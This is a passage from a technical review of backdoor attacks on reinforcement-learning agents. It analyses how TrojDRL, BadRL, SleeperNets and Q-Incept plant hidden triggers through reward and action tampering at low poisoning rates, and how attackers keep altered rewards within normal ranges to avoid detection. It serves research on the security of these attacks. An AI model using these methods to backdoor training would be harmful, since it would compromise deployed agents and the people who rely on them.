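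A training step in those results is therefore probably something larger than a single move, such as one update of the network. Cui and colleagues say they adopted TrojDRL's attack setting. In the code that Kiourti and colleagues used, each update covers 160 moves by default, so 30,000 updates would be 4.8 million moves, and the budget would allow more than a hundred altered moves. That number is more believable, but nothing in Cui and colleagues' paper confirms it.

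The claim that BadRL needs a tenth of the tampering compares its rate of 0.003% with the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues used in runs of 80 million steps. The two sets of runs may differ in length, so the number of changes may not differ by the same factor. The comparison with TrojDRL at equal rates avoids this problem.

### What the low rate costs the attacker

A BadRL attacker alters fewer steps than a TrojDRL attacker but also needs a simulator of the victim's task before the attack begins, to estimate $Q^{*}$. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker can run this simulator for as long as they like. For a self-driving car, they suggest, the attacker could collect data by driving their own vehicles in similar areas. Rathbun and colleagues consider such access a much stronger assumption than TrojDRL's, and an unlikely one when the victim trains on a proprietary task. The poisoning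 rate excludes steps in the attacker's simulator.

To force actions, an attacker must control what the learner does during training, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does. Fitting the trigger requires the policy network's gradients, which give the direction in which each example would shift the network's parameters. Cui and colleagues call BadRL a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm. This seems inconsistent with fitting the trigger, and Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs access to the gradients of the victim's own network. An attacker could perhaps fit the trigger to a substitute policy trained in the simulator, but the trigger would then have to work on a network it was not fitted to.

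### Which part of the attack saves steps?

Cui and colleagues removed the forced actions and the fitted trigger in turn, and tested each version on Breakout at three poisoning rates. They replaced the fitted trigger with a hand-made one, a randomly shaped patch, but still searched for a good position and color for it.

| Version of BadRL | Measure | 0.3% of steps | 0.03% | 0.003% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
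| Full attack | ASR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Clean performance | 23.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| No forced actions | ASR | 100% | 81.6% | 87.6% |
| | Clean performance | 52.5% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Hand-made trigger | ASR | 100% | 93.3% | 4.0% |
| | Clean performance | 0.2% | 83.8% | 98.0% |

At 0.003%, removing the forced actions lowered the ASR by 12 percentage points, while replacing the fitted trigger with a hand-made one lowered it by 96. The hand-made trigger worked well at 0.03%, roughly the rate at which TrojDRL succeeds, but failed at 0.003%. This suggests that the fitted trigger is what makes the very low rate possible.

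The version with the hand-made trigger is close to TrojDRL with chosen states instead of evenly spaced ones, but its ASR of 4.0% was well below TrojDRL's 26.8% at the same rate. The comparison is imperfect because the two attacks used different patches and Cui and colleagues tested them on different states. Still, it provides no evidence that choosing states reduces the number of training steps an attacker must alter.

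How the attacker optimizes the trigger also matters. Cui and colleagues tried a variant in which they optimized it to directly disrupt the policy's choice of action, as in an evasion attack. This variant achieved an ASR of 100% on Pong and Q\*bert but only 0.4% on Breakout, and clean performance on Q\*bert fell to 83%. They attribute its weakness to changes in the policy during training, since a pattern that disrupts the policy's choices at one point may not do so later.

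A search for a good trigger might also find a pattern that changes a network's decisions without any poisoning. Kiourti and colleagues ran a control for this by testing how a normally trained policy responds to their trigger, but none of the four measures that Cui and colleagues report for BadRL covers it. Part of BadRL's success could therefore come from the pattern itself rather than the altered rewards.

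### A test with a hand-made trigger

Rathbun and colleagues later ran BadRL with a hand-made trigger when they compared it with *SleeperNets* on six tasks. They apparently left out forced actions too, because they wanted to compare attackers who alter only observations and rewards. This is the clearest test of state choice because their versions of BadRL and TrojDRL had the same trigger, the same budget on each task and fixed rewards of $\pm c$.

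| Task | ASR, BadRL with a hand-made trigger | ASR, TrojDRL without forced actions |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 70.6% | 86.7% |
| Q*bert | 47.2% | 98.4% |
| Car Racing | 44.1% | 73.0% |
| Bitcoin trading | 38.8% | 97.5% |
| Highway Merge | 0.2% | 57.2% |

BadRL came second on every task. With only three seeds per result, some of the gaps are uncertain. On Car Racing, for example, the standard deviation was about 47 percentage points for both attacks. On Highway Merge, however, BadRL failed in every run, and the policy's clean return was the same as an untampered policy's.

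Rathbun and colleagues explain that very few states on Highway Merge have a high attack value. The attacker therefore poisons only occasionally, and the actual poisoning rate falls far below the budget of 0.5%. A larger budget helped only at the top of the range. With $c=40$, the ASR stayed at or below 0.3% for budgets up to 1% of steps, then rose to 10.9% at 2.5% and 37.4% at 5%. (Their table of these results appears to swap the labels of BadRL and TrojDRL, because it lists under BadRL the 57.2% that their text gives for TrojDRL.)

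Measuring the ASR with the trigger in every state of an episode also puts BadRL at a disadvantage, because a BadRL attacker would never choose many of those states, during training or afterwards. A policy that learned the target action only in a few dangerous states would score poorly even if it did what the attacker wanted.

On Q\*bert, BadRL's poisoning rate eventually came close to the budget, so a shortage of poisoned steps cannot fully explain its lower ASR. The rewards may also have been too small. Raising $c$ from 1 to 5 increased BadRL's ASR from 15% to 47% on Q\*bert and from 41% to 99% on Breakout, while TrojDRL reached 88% and 98.5% with $c=1$. This fits the condition $2c>V_A(s)$, since an attacker who targets states with large value gaps needs larger rewards to overcome them. But on Highway Merge, raising $c$ from 10 to 50 made no difference to BadRL, so a shortage of poisoned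 steps is the likelier cause there.

### State choice against trigger fitting

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* attributes BadRL's reduction in altered training steps to its selection of critical states, and Cui and colleagues say that much of the attack's effectiveness comes from deciding when to attack. The ablations fit this view only for the damage done after training. They suggest that the reduction in altered training steps comes mainly from the fitted trigger and, to a lesser extent, from forced actions.

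A later paper from another group, *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also shows how much the trigger matters. Its attack adds the trigger at intervals instead of in the most damaging states. The attack looks for the input variable that most affects the policy, then searches for the value that makes the target action most likely. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack scored 0.98 with the fitted value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the variable's observed range and 0.16 with a random value. The score is the harmonic mean of ASR and clean performance, which is high only if both are high. If a trigger already pushes the policy toward the target action, the policy probably has less to learn from the altered rewards.

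Li and colleagues also reran BadRL and TrojDRL on nine control tasks, with three learning algorithms on each. BadRL had the higher average attack success rate (ASR) on five tasks and TrojDRL on four. BadRL's clean performance was higher on seven of the nine. On Hopper, for example, BadRL's average ASR was 54% and TrojDRL's was 77%, but BadRL kept 86% of normal performance and TrojDRL only 52%. Poisoning only selected states may do less harm to ordinary behavior, but their version of BadRL also tunes its trigger, so the choice of states may not be the reason.

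Neither Cui and colleagues nor Rathbun and colleagues tested a fitted trigger on evenly spaced steps. That experiment would settle the question more directly. If that version also reached an ASR of 100% on Breakout at 0.003%, the attacker would need to estimate $Q^{*}$ only after training, to decide when to show the trigger.

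## When does a fixed bonus fail, and what does a state-dependent one achieve?

TrojDRL and BadRL use static reward poisoning, which sets the reward to a fixed $\pm c$ on triggered steps. Rathbun and colleagues proved in *SleeperNets* that for any fixed $c$ and any poisoning rate, static poisoning fails on at least one task. They proposed dynamic reward poisoning, which calculates each altered reward from the future value the agent could gain or lose in that state. Their attack reached an ASR of 100% on six tasks, but the calculated rewards account for less of that success than the theory suggests.

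### A task in which the bonus is too small

The proof assumes the attacker has already chosen a bonus $c$ and a poisoning rate $\beta$. Rathbun and colleagues then construct a task with three states: Start, Survive and Terminate. From Start, the target action $a^{+}$ leads to Terminate, where the episode ends with no reward. The other action, $a_1$, leads to Survive, where the agent receives a reward of $c$ on every step forever.

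Suppose the trigger appears at Start. The target action earns the bonus $c$ and nothing afterwards. The other action costs $c$ but leads to an endless series of rewards. The trigger may reappear in Survive, but a policy that has learned the backdoor then takes the target action and earns $+c$, the same as the honest reward. The two action values are therefore

$$Q(\delta(\text{Start}),a^{+})=c,\qquad Q(\delta(\text{Start}),a_1)=-c+\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

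The other action is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3, a threshold that does not depend on $c$ or $\beta$. At $\gamma=0.99$, that action is worth $98c$. Rathbun and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2 because they do not discount the first reward in Survive, but the conclusion is the same.

This doesn't mean that a larger bonus never helps on a given task. In the proof, the honest reward in Survive equals the attacker's bonus, so doubling the bonus also doubles what the attacker has to outweigh. If Survive instead pays a fixed $h$ per step, the target action is best when

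$$c\left[2-\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right]>\frac{(1-\beta)\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,h$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and a poisoning rate of 0.03%, a bonus of about $50h$ would be enough. Above a rate of about 2%, the bracket is negative and no bonus works, because raising $c$ adds more to the future bonuses in Survive than to the reward for the target action. At the low rates in most backdoor papers, a fixed bonus fails on this task only because it would have to be very large.

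### A task in which the bonus spoils ordinary behavior

A fixed bonus can also lower the clean return. In another constructed task, a policy can take a fast route with two intermediate states or a slow route with three. Both routes give a reward of $c$ on leaving the last intermediate state. The fast route is worth $\gamma^2c$ and the slow one $\gamma^3c$, so an untampered policy takes the fast one.

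During poisoned training, each intermediate state carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, and a policy that has learned the backdoor collects $+c$ there. Seen from an untriggered Start, the routes are now worth

$$Q(\text{fast})=\gamma\beta c+\gamma^2c,\qquad Q(\text{slow})=\gamma\beta c+\gamma^2\beta c+\gamma^3c$$

The slow route is better when $\gamma>1-\beta$, because the extra chance to collect a bonus then outweighs the loss from receiving the final reward a step later. A delivery cart trained this way might take detours through the warehouse even when no trigger is present.

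At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.995, and at 0.03% it would have to exceed 0.9997. The problem is therefore mild at low rates if the bonus is no larger than the honest reward. With a fixed final reward $h$, however, the slow route wins when

$$\frac{c}{h}>\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}{\gamma\beta}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and a rate of 0.5%, a bonus just over twice the honest reward is enough to change the route. At 0.03%, it would have to be about 34 times the honest reward.

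An attacker who uses a fixed bonus may therefore have to choose between a weak backdoor and a damaged policy. When Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL on Car Racing, a driving game, raising $c$ from 5 to 10 increased the average ASR from 18% to 73% but cut the clean return from 96% to 27% of an untampered policy's. The runs varied widely, and the experiment doesn't show that extra bonuses caused the loss.

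*UNIDOOR* (2025) argues that an attacker can't choose a suitable fixed reward in advance, because unpoisoned rewards differ between tasks and the policy keeps changing during training. Its attack instead monitors the policy's performance and adjusts the backdoor reward as training proceeds.

### How the altered reward cancels the future

Dynamic reward poisoning subtracts the value of whatever comes after a triggered step. In the theoretical version, the attacker knows the value $V$ of every state under the current policy in the altered task. Let $R$ be the honest reward. The altered reward $R'$ is

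$$R'=\begin{cases}R(s,a,s') & \text{on an ordinary step that leads to an ordinary state}\\ R(s,a,s')-\gamma V(\delta(s'))+\gamma V(s') & \text{on an ordinary step that leads to a triggered state}\\ \mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s') & \text{on a triggered step}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. In the middle line, $s'$ is the next state as it would look without the trigger.

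The delivery cart's two earlier situations show what happens on a triggered step, again with "forward" as the target action.

| State with the trigger added | Action | Discounted value of next state | Altered reward | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf ahead | Forward | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Shelf ahead | Brake | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Open aisle | Forward | 7.425 | −6.425 | 1 |
| Open aisle | Left | 8.91 | −8.91 | 0 |

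In both states, driving forward ends up worth 1 and the alternative 0. The attacker doesn't need to find a $c$ that suits both.

The individual changes aren't necessarily smaller than with a fixed bonus, though. In the open aisle, static rewards of +1 and −1 were enough, while the dynamic rewards are about −6 and −9. Their size depends on the total future value of the next state, even if the choice of action barely affects that value. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, a triggered step at $\gamma=0.99$ would need a reward of around −99. Rathbun and colleagues name unlimited reward changes as the main limitation of *SleeperNets*, because a victim who looks for outliers might notice them. In later work, Rathbun and colleagues found that the attack fails on several tasks if rewards must stay within their normal range.

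Cancelling the future value lowers the value of the state in front of the shelf from 6.7 to at most 1 when the trigger is present. Without a correction, the learner would undervalue whatever the cart did just before. If the policy drives forward half the time when the trigger is present, the triggered state is worth 0.5, so the attacker adds $0.99\times(6.7-0.5)\approx6.1$ to the reward on the preceding step. This also removes the incentive to take detours, since reaching a triggered state no longer yields a higher return than reaching the same state without the trigger.

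### What the theorems guarantee

Let $M$ be the honest task, $M'$ the altered one, $S$ the set of ordinary states and $S_p$ the set of triggered states. Rathbun and colleagues prove two lemmas that hold for every policy $\pi$:

$$V^{M'}_{\pi}(s_p)=\pi(s_p,a^{+})\quad\text{for all }s_p\in S_p$$

$$V^{M'}_{\pi}(s)=V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for all }s\in S$$

The top line means that a triggered state is worth exactly the probability that the policy takes the target action there, because everything else in its value cancels. The bottom line means that ordinary states keep their honest values. This is because, after the correction on the preceding step, the difference between an ordinary state's altered and honest values equals $\gamma$ times the average difference over the next states. The largest difference anywhere therefore can't exceed $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is below 1,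 it must be zero.

The two theorems apply these results to optimal policies. One is that a policy is optimal in the triggered states of $M'$ if and only if it always takes the target action there:

$$V^{M'}_{\pi^{*}}(s_p)\ge V^{M'}_{\pi}(s_p)\ \ \forall s_p\in S_p,\ \forall\pi\iff\pi^{*}(s_p,a^{+})=1\ \ \forall s_p\in S_p$$

The other is that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in $M$:

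$$V^{M'}_{\pi^{*}}(s)\ge V^{M'}_{\pi}(s)\ \ \forall s\in S,\ \forall\pi\iff V^{M}_{\pi^{*}}(s)\ge V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\ \ \forall s\in S,\ \forall\pi$$

A learner that finds the best policy for the altered task therefore meets both of the attacker's goals.

The proofs assume that triggered states never occur in the honest task ($S_p\cap S=\emptyset$) and that the trigger function $\delta$ is invertible, so each triggered state comes from exactly one ordinary state. A patch that overwrites pixels can break invertibility, because two images that differ only under the patch become identical. This matters little in practice because the attacker sees the ordinary state before adding the trigger and never has to recover it.

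Rathbun and colleagues say the attack is guaranteed to succeed "in the limit", meaning once training has found an optimal policy. The theorems hold at any poisoning rate, even one in a billion, as long as training goes on long enough. They don't specify how many triggered steps the policy needs to learn the backdoor. A real training run is finite, and a neural network may settle on a policy that isn't optimal. The learner also has to try the target action often enough to discover that it is rewarded.

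### How SleeperNets estimates future value

A real attacker doesn't know $V$. *SleeperNets* is an outer-loop attack, so it waits for the episode to finish and adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed each state:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\sum_{i=t}^{|H|}\gamma^{i-t}r_i$$

Here $|H|$ is the length of the episode. The attack picks steps at random up to the budget, stamps the trigger on their observations and rewrites the rewards:

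$$r_t\leftarrow\pm c-\alpha\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$$

$$r_{t-1}\leftarrow r_{t-1}-\gamma r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_t)$$

The sign is positive for the target action and negative for any other. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the future value the attack cancels. At $\alpha=1$ the attack cancels all of it, as in the theory. At $\alpha=0$ it cancels none, so the reward on the triggered step is the same $\pm c$ that TrojDRL uses.

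The estimate is correct on average, but an estimate from a single episode can be far off. If the cart crashed ten steps later for an unrelated reason, that crash would still count in the estimate. The bonus $c$ therefore has to be large enough to distinguish from the noise, which the theory doesn't require.

The published formula for the preceding step also seems to overcorrect. It subtracts the new reward $r_t$ and adds back the whole estimated value of the state, although the later rewards are still in the record, so the return from the preceding step is too high by $\gamma^2\hat V(s_{t+1})$. Subtracting only the change in $r_t$ would avoid this, and the same group's later attack, Q-Incept, does so. If the *SleeperNets* code follows the published formula, the guarantee for ordinary states holds only approximately.

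### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on the six tasks they used to compare TrojDRL and BadRL. The victims learned with PPO, and each result came from three random seeds. On the four tasks with image observations, the trigger was a 6×6 checkerboard at the top of the frame. On Safety Car, it was four distance readings that indicated an obstacle on every side of the robot, which can't occur because the task has only one such obstacle.

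*SleeperNets* reached an ASR of 100% on every task, while neither TrojDRL without forced actions nor BadRL with a hand-made trigger reached 100% on any task. The table shows clean return as a percentage of an untampered policy's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | Budget, as a share of steps | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
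| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

These figures are the best results from several settings. Rathbun and colleagues tried two values of $c$ for every attack, and for *SleeperNets* they combined each with three values of $\alpha$. The best result on each task was therefore chosen from six settings for *SleeperNets* and from two for each of the other attacks. However, they chose the budgets and, on most tasks, the values of $c$ to suit TrojDRL and BadRL.

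The selection hardly affects the ASR on Breakout and Safety Car, where all six settings reached 100%, but it matters more for the clean return. On Safety Car, the other five settings kept between 73.6% and 94.0% of normal performance, with standard deviations of 30 to 43 percentage points. The 96.5% reported for Safety Car, the lowest clean return in the main results, is therefore optimistic.

### The sharp threshold on Highway Merge

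Rathbun and colleagues varied the budget on Highway Merge while keeping $c$ at 40 and $\alpha$ at 0.

| Budget, as a share of steps | ASR | Clean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 77.4% |

Raising the budget from 0.1% to 0.25%, or from 100 to 250 triggered steps per 100,000 steps of training, took the attack from almost complete failure to almost complete success. The jump is unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviation was below 2 percentage points at both budgets.

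Both budgets used the same rewards, so the target action was almost certainly still the best one in triggered states at 0.1%. The attack probably failed at that budget because the network saw too few examples. The theorems don't account for such a threshold, and Rathbun and colleagues measured it this closely on only one task. It may differ for another network, trigger or length of training.

TrojDRL needed about ten times the budget to get a similar result, with an ASR of 92.1% at 2.5% of steps. (This again assumes that the published budget table swaps the labels of TrojDRL and BadRL.)

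In another test, Rathbun and colleagues fixed the budget at 0.5% and varied the size of the bonus.

| $c$ | ASR, SleeperNets | ASR, TrojDRL | Clean return, SleeperNets | Clean return, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| 40 | 100% | 57.2% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 56.7% | 98.9% | 90.8% |

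*SleeperNets* did better with a bonus of 10 than TrojDRL with 50. But $\alpha$ was 0 here too, so both attacks set the reward on triggered steps to $\pm c$. The advantage must therefore come from other differences between the attacks, not from full dynamic reward poisoning.

One such difference is the correction on the preceding step. Without it, a bonus or penalty of 40 also distorts the returns of earlier steps, which makes ordinary driving harder to learn. The other difference is when the victim sees the trigger. A TrojDRL victim sees it while driving and may act on it, which can cause a crash, whereas a *SleeperNets* victim never sees it while driving. Rathbun and colleagues credit the outer-loop approach, but they didn't test it separately from the correction.

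### When cancelling future value matters

The experiments that varied $\alpha$ are a better test of dynamic reward poisoning. The table shows the average ASR on the three tasks where $\alpha$ made the most consistent difference or where the attack was hardest.

| Task and bonus | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing, $c=5$ | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car Racing, $c=10$ | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
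| Highway Merge, $c=5$ | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway Merge, $c=10$ | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert, $c=1$ | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

Car Racing is the clearest case for the theory. Cancelling all the future value raised the ASR from about 22% to 100% with the same bonus and budget. The 22% may be no better than having no backdoor, because unsuccessful attacks of all three kinds ended up between 18% and 23% on this task, which could be how often a policy turns right anyway.

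On the other five tasks, *SleeperNets* reached at least 99.9% with $\alpha=0$ and the right $c$. A fixed bonus was enough on most of the tasks, provided the attacker edited the record afterwards and corrected the preceding step. Dynamic rewards mainly spare the attacker from finding the right bonus. On Q\*bert, for example, raising $c$ to 5 worked as well as raising $\alpha$.

In Highway Merge with $c=5$, the ASR averaged only 33.5%, although in theory any positive bonus is enough at $\alpha=1$. The standard deviation was 57.7 percentage points, which with three runs means that one succeeded almost completely and two failed. The average is therefore a poor guide for an attacker, who gets only one training run. A larger bonus probably helped because it stood out more clearly from the noise in the estimated values.

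### Why the annealed rates are so low

The smallest published poisoning rates, 0.001% of steps on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading, come from annealing, which means pausing the tampering while the attack success rate is 100%. Rathbun and colleagues applied this to all three attacks. *SleeperNets* benefited most because it often reached 100% early in training, but it had no such advantage over the other attacks on Highway Merge.

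The attack could use its full budget until the policy had learned the target action, so these are not the rates needed to create the backdoor from scratch. Rathbun and colleagues chose these budgets because lower ones significantly reduced the attack success rate, although *SleeperNets* usually performed best at the lower budgets.

They don't specify whether the low figures are averages over the whole run or rates late in training. If they are averages and the attacker never had to resume, a simple calculation shows how they arise. Let $\beta_0$ be the starting rate and $f$ the fraction of the run before the ASR reaches 100%. The average rate is then

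$$\bar\beta=f\beta_0$$

On Breakout, 0.001% would mean that the attacker tampered at the full 0.03% for the first thirtieth of the run and then stopped. On the trading task, the attacker would have tampered for the first 12% of the run. If the figures are instead rates late in training, they measure only how much tampering is needed to maintain a backdoor that the policy has already learned.

An attacker who used a budget of 0.001% from the start would have to space the triggered steps on Breakout about 100,000 steps apart, compared with about 3,300 at the full budget. The total number of triggered steps might be the same, but the network would have much more time between them to forget what it had learned. Cui and colleagues attributed the weakness of hand-made triggers at low rates to this kind of forgetting. Rathbun and colleagues didn't report a run that started at the annealed rate,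 so it is unknown whether the backdoor would form.

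## How large must each reward change be if rewards are capped?

A poisoning rate is the share of steps altered, so it doesn't show how much each reward changed. In their work on adversarial inception, Rathbun and colleagues examined the size of the changes on Q\*bert, where honest rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.3% of steps, TrojDRL and *SleeperNets* produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6. Even if every altered reward were off by 6, the average reward per step would shift by only 0.018. An engineer might not notice that shift in the averages, but would find values that the game can't produce by checking individual rewards.

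If altered rewards must stay within the range of unaltered ones, each can outweigh only a limited loss of future reward. Under this cap, TrojDRL and SleeperNets fail on many tasks, and a larger budget often doesn't help. Rathbun and colleagues found a way around this limitation, but it requires altering recorded actions as well as rewards.

### The most a capped reward can do

Let $L$ and $U$ be the lowest and highest rewards in the honest task. On a triggered step, the best the attacker can do with rewards alone is to give $U$ for the target action and $L$ for every other action. For an isolated triggered step, the condition for the target action to be the best one becomes

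$$U-L>\gamma\left[V(s'_{*})-V(s'_{+})\right]$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is 1, so the attacker can make up for the loss of at most about one full-sized reward.

TrojDRL's original rewards of +1 and −1 fit the range that Kiourti and colleagues assume, but a game that never takes points away would not normally give a reward of −1. Replacing the −1 with 0 halves the attacker's advantage, because the gap between the two rewards falls from 2 to 1.

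The same cap can be strict on one task and loose on another, because a single severe penalty in the honest task widens the range of rewards the attacker can use. Suppose the delivery cart's honest rewards run from −20 for a crash to 1 for good progress. The attacker can then create a difference of 21, which exceeds the gap of 13 in front of the shelf. With a reward of 1, driving forward is worth $1-5=-4$, while braking with a reward of −20 is worth $-20+8=-12$.

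### A task in which no capped reward is enough

The task that Rathbun and colleagues used to show the limits of forced actions has only one decision. From the starting state, the target action ends the episode with nothing. The other action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, so its return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to the starting state and must keep rewards between 0 and 1. The target action earns at most 1. The other action earns at least 0, followed by the same endless rewards, which have a discounted value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The target action therefore earns less than the other action whenever $\gamma/(1-\gamma)>1$, that is, when $\gamma>1/2$.

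| Discount factor | Target action, capped | Other action, capped | Fixed $\pm c$ needed without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | above 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | above 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | above 49.5 |

The last column assumes that the trigger doesn't reappear after the starting state. A cap also defeats dynamic reward poisoning here, because at $\gamma=0.99$ the cap raises the reward for the other action from −99 to 0, which leaves the same comparison of 1 against 99.

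### Why forced actions don't help

Forcing the target action, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, leaves both values unchanged. Rathbun and colleagues model it as a policy that takes the target action with probability $\rho$ in a triggered state $s_p$ and otherwise follows the learner's own policy:

$$\pi_{\rho}(s_p,a)=\rho\,\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]+(1-\rho)\,\pi(s_p,a)$$

The probability $\rho$ affects only which action the learner tries, not the return that follows it.

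A related limit applies to policy replacement, which uses no trigger. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) constructs a task with two states and two steps. In the first state, the target action earns 0.25 and keeps the learner there, so following the target policy earns 0.5 in total. The other action leads to the second state, where the target action earns 0.6. The attacker can cut the reward for leaving the first state to 0, but leaving still earns 0.6 in total, which is more than the target policy earns.

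This attacker may change rewards only for actions that depart from the target policy, which keeps the total change small over a long run. Without this restriction, the attacker could solve the problem by raising the 0.25.

Rangi and colleagues show that combining reward and action tampering is enough. Whenever the learner chooses the wrong action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the example, trying to leave now earns 0 and then 0.25, which is less than 0.5. Unlike with TrojDRL's forced actions, the learner records the action it chose even though the outcome comes from the target action.

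### Altering the recorded action

Adversarial inception breaks the same link in the opposite direction. The learner takes a good action and gets a good outcome. The attacker then replaces that action with the target action in the stored record, so the outcome seems to follow from an action the learner did not take.

For example, suppose the cart brakes in front of the shelf and reaches a state with a discounted value of 8. The attacker then adds the trigger to the stored image and changes "brake" to "forward". Driving forward now appears to lead to a value of 8 instead of −5. This removes the gap of 13 that the attacker would otherwise need a large reward to close, so a small bonus within the normal range is enough to put the target action ahead.

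In the task with one decision, the target action now appears to lead to the endless rewards and also earns a bonus of 1. The target action is worth 10 and the other action 9 at $\gamma=0.9$, and they are worth 100 and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. The advantage is 1 in both cases, so a higher discount factor no longer defeats the attack.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical version, the target action is optimal in every triggered state. They also prove that a policy is optimal in ordinary states of the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the honest task. Their argument for triggered states shows only that no other action is better. The bonus in their formula depends on the preceding reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the preceding and current rewards are both 0, the bonus and the penalty disappear, and the target action may only tie for best.

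Their practical attack, Q-Incept, instead sets the reward to the highest or lowest value seen so far, which gave higher attack success rates. It estimates action values with a second network and more often selects steps where the learner's action was unusually good or bad. Steps with good outcomes are useful to relabel as the target action, while those with bad outcomes make the other actions look worse.

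The attack also adjusts the preceding reward to protect ordinary behavior, but the cap can block this adjustment. If the attacker raises a reward from 0 to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, the preceding reward should fall by 0.99, but it can't if it is already 0. The guarantee for ordinary states is therefore only approximate in practice.

Q-Incept changed the action on roughly half of the triggered steps in most tasks. On CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, the share rose from about 50% early in training to about 87% by the end. These action changes are a large part of the tampering, but the size of the reward changes doesn't reflect them.

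### Results under the cap

The effect of the cap is visible in three Atari games, where the capped and uncapped experiments used the same nominal poisoning rate of 0.3%. The uncapped figures come from Rathbun and colleagues' later work on untrusted simulators, which used $c=5$ and apparently no cap. TrojDRL forced actions in both sets of experiments.

| Game | SleeperNets ASR, no cap | SleeperNets ASR, capped | TrojDRL ASR, no cap | TrojDRL ASR, capped |
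|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 100% | 55.6% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 100% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 100% | 11.3% | 98.6% | 13.5% |

The uncapped TrojDRL figure for Q\*bert matches the one in *SleeperNets* for $c=1$ and a budget of 0.03%, so it may come from those earlier runs. But the drop is so large and consistent that a difference in settings probably doesn't explain it.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the capped attacks on seven tasks with PPO, using two budgets per task and five random seeds. For each task, the table below uses the lower budget if Q-Incept reached 100% with it, and the higher budget otherwise. The number of steps is the budget multiplied by the length of the run, so it is an upper limit.

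| Task | Budget | Triggered steps | Q-Incept ASR | SleeperNets ASR | TrojDRL ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.05% | 7,500 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Safety Car | 0.05% | 1,500 | 100% | 84.0% | 53.4% |
| Q\*bert | 0.1% | 15,000 | 100% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 30,000 | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 120,000 | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 50,000 | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
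| Highway Merge | 10% | 10,000 | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The 10% budget on Highway Merge is the highest in the table, but it amounts to fewer steps than the 0.1% budget on Q\*bert. A Highway Merge run lasts 100,000 steps, compared with 15 million for Q\*bert.

The differences between tasks fit the condition on $U-L$. On Breakout, the target action is to do nothing, which the player can often do for several steps without harm. On Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately. On Highway Merge, a crash ends the episode, and all unaltered rewards are positive, so the cap prevents the attacker from giving a negative reward for ignoring the trigger.

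TrojDRL's success on Breakout is still surprising, because it failed there when Kiourti and colleagues tried it without a penalty, and a floor of 0 also rules out penalties. Rathbun and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a larger trigger, and either could explain the difference.

The earlier attacks were less effective with a larger budget on both Frogger and Pacman. On Frogger, raising the budget from 0.1% to 0.3% reduced the ASR from 45.9% to 0.0% for *SleeperNets* and from 44.0% to 4.4% for TrojDRL. A capped reward too small to make the target action the best one would explain this, because extra triggered steps would then help the learner discover that another action is better.

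Q-Incept did little damage to ordinary play on the four Atari games at the budgets in the table.

| Game | Clean return, Q-Incept | Return of an untampered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 17,749 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 392 | 380 |
| Pacman | 583 | 629 |
| Breakout | 456 | 477 |

Results for Pacman at the lower budget of 0.1% were less favorable, with a clean return of 457 and an ASR of only 60.1%. Returns on that game vary widely even without tampering (standard deviation 237).

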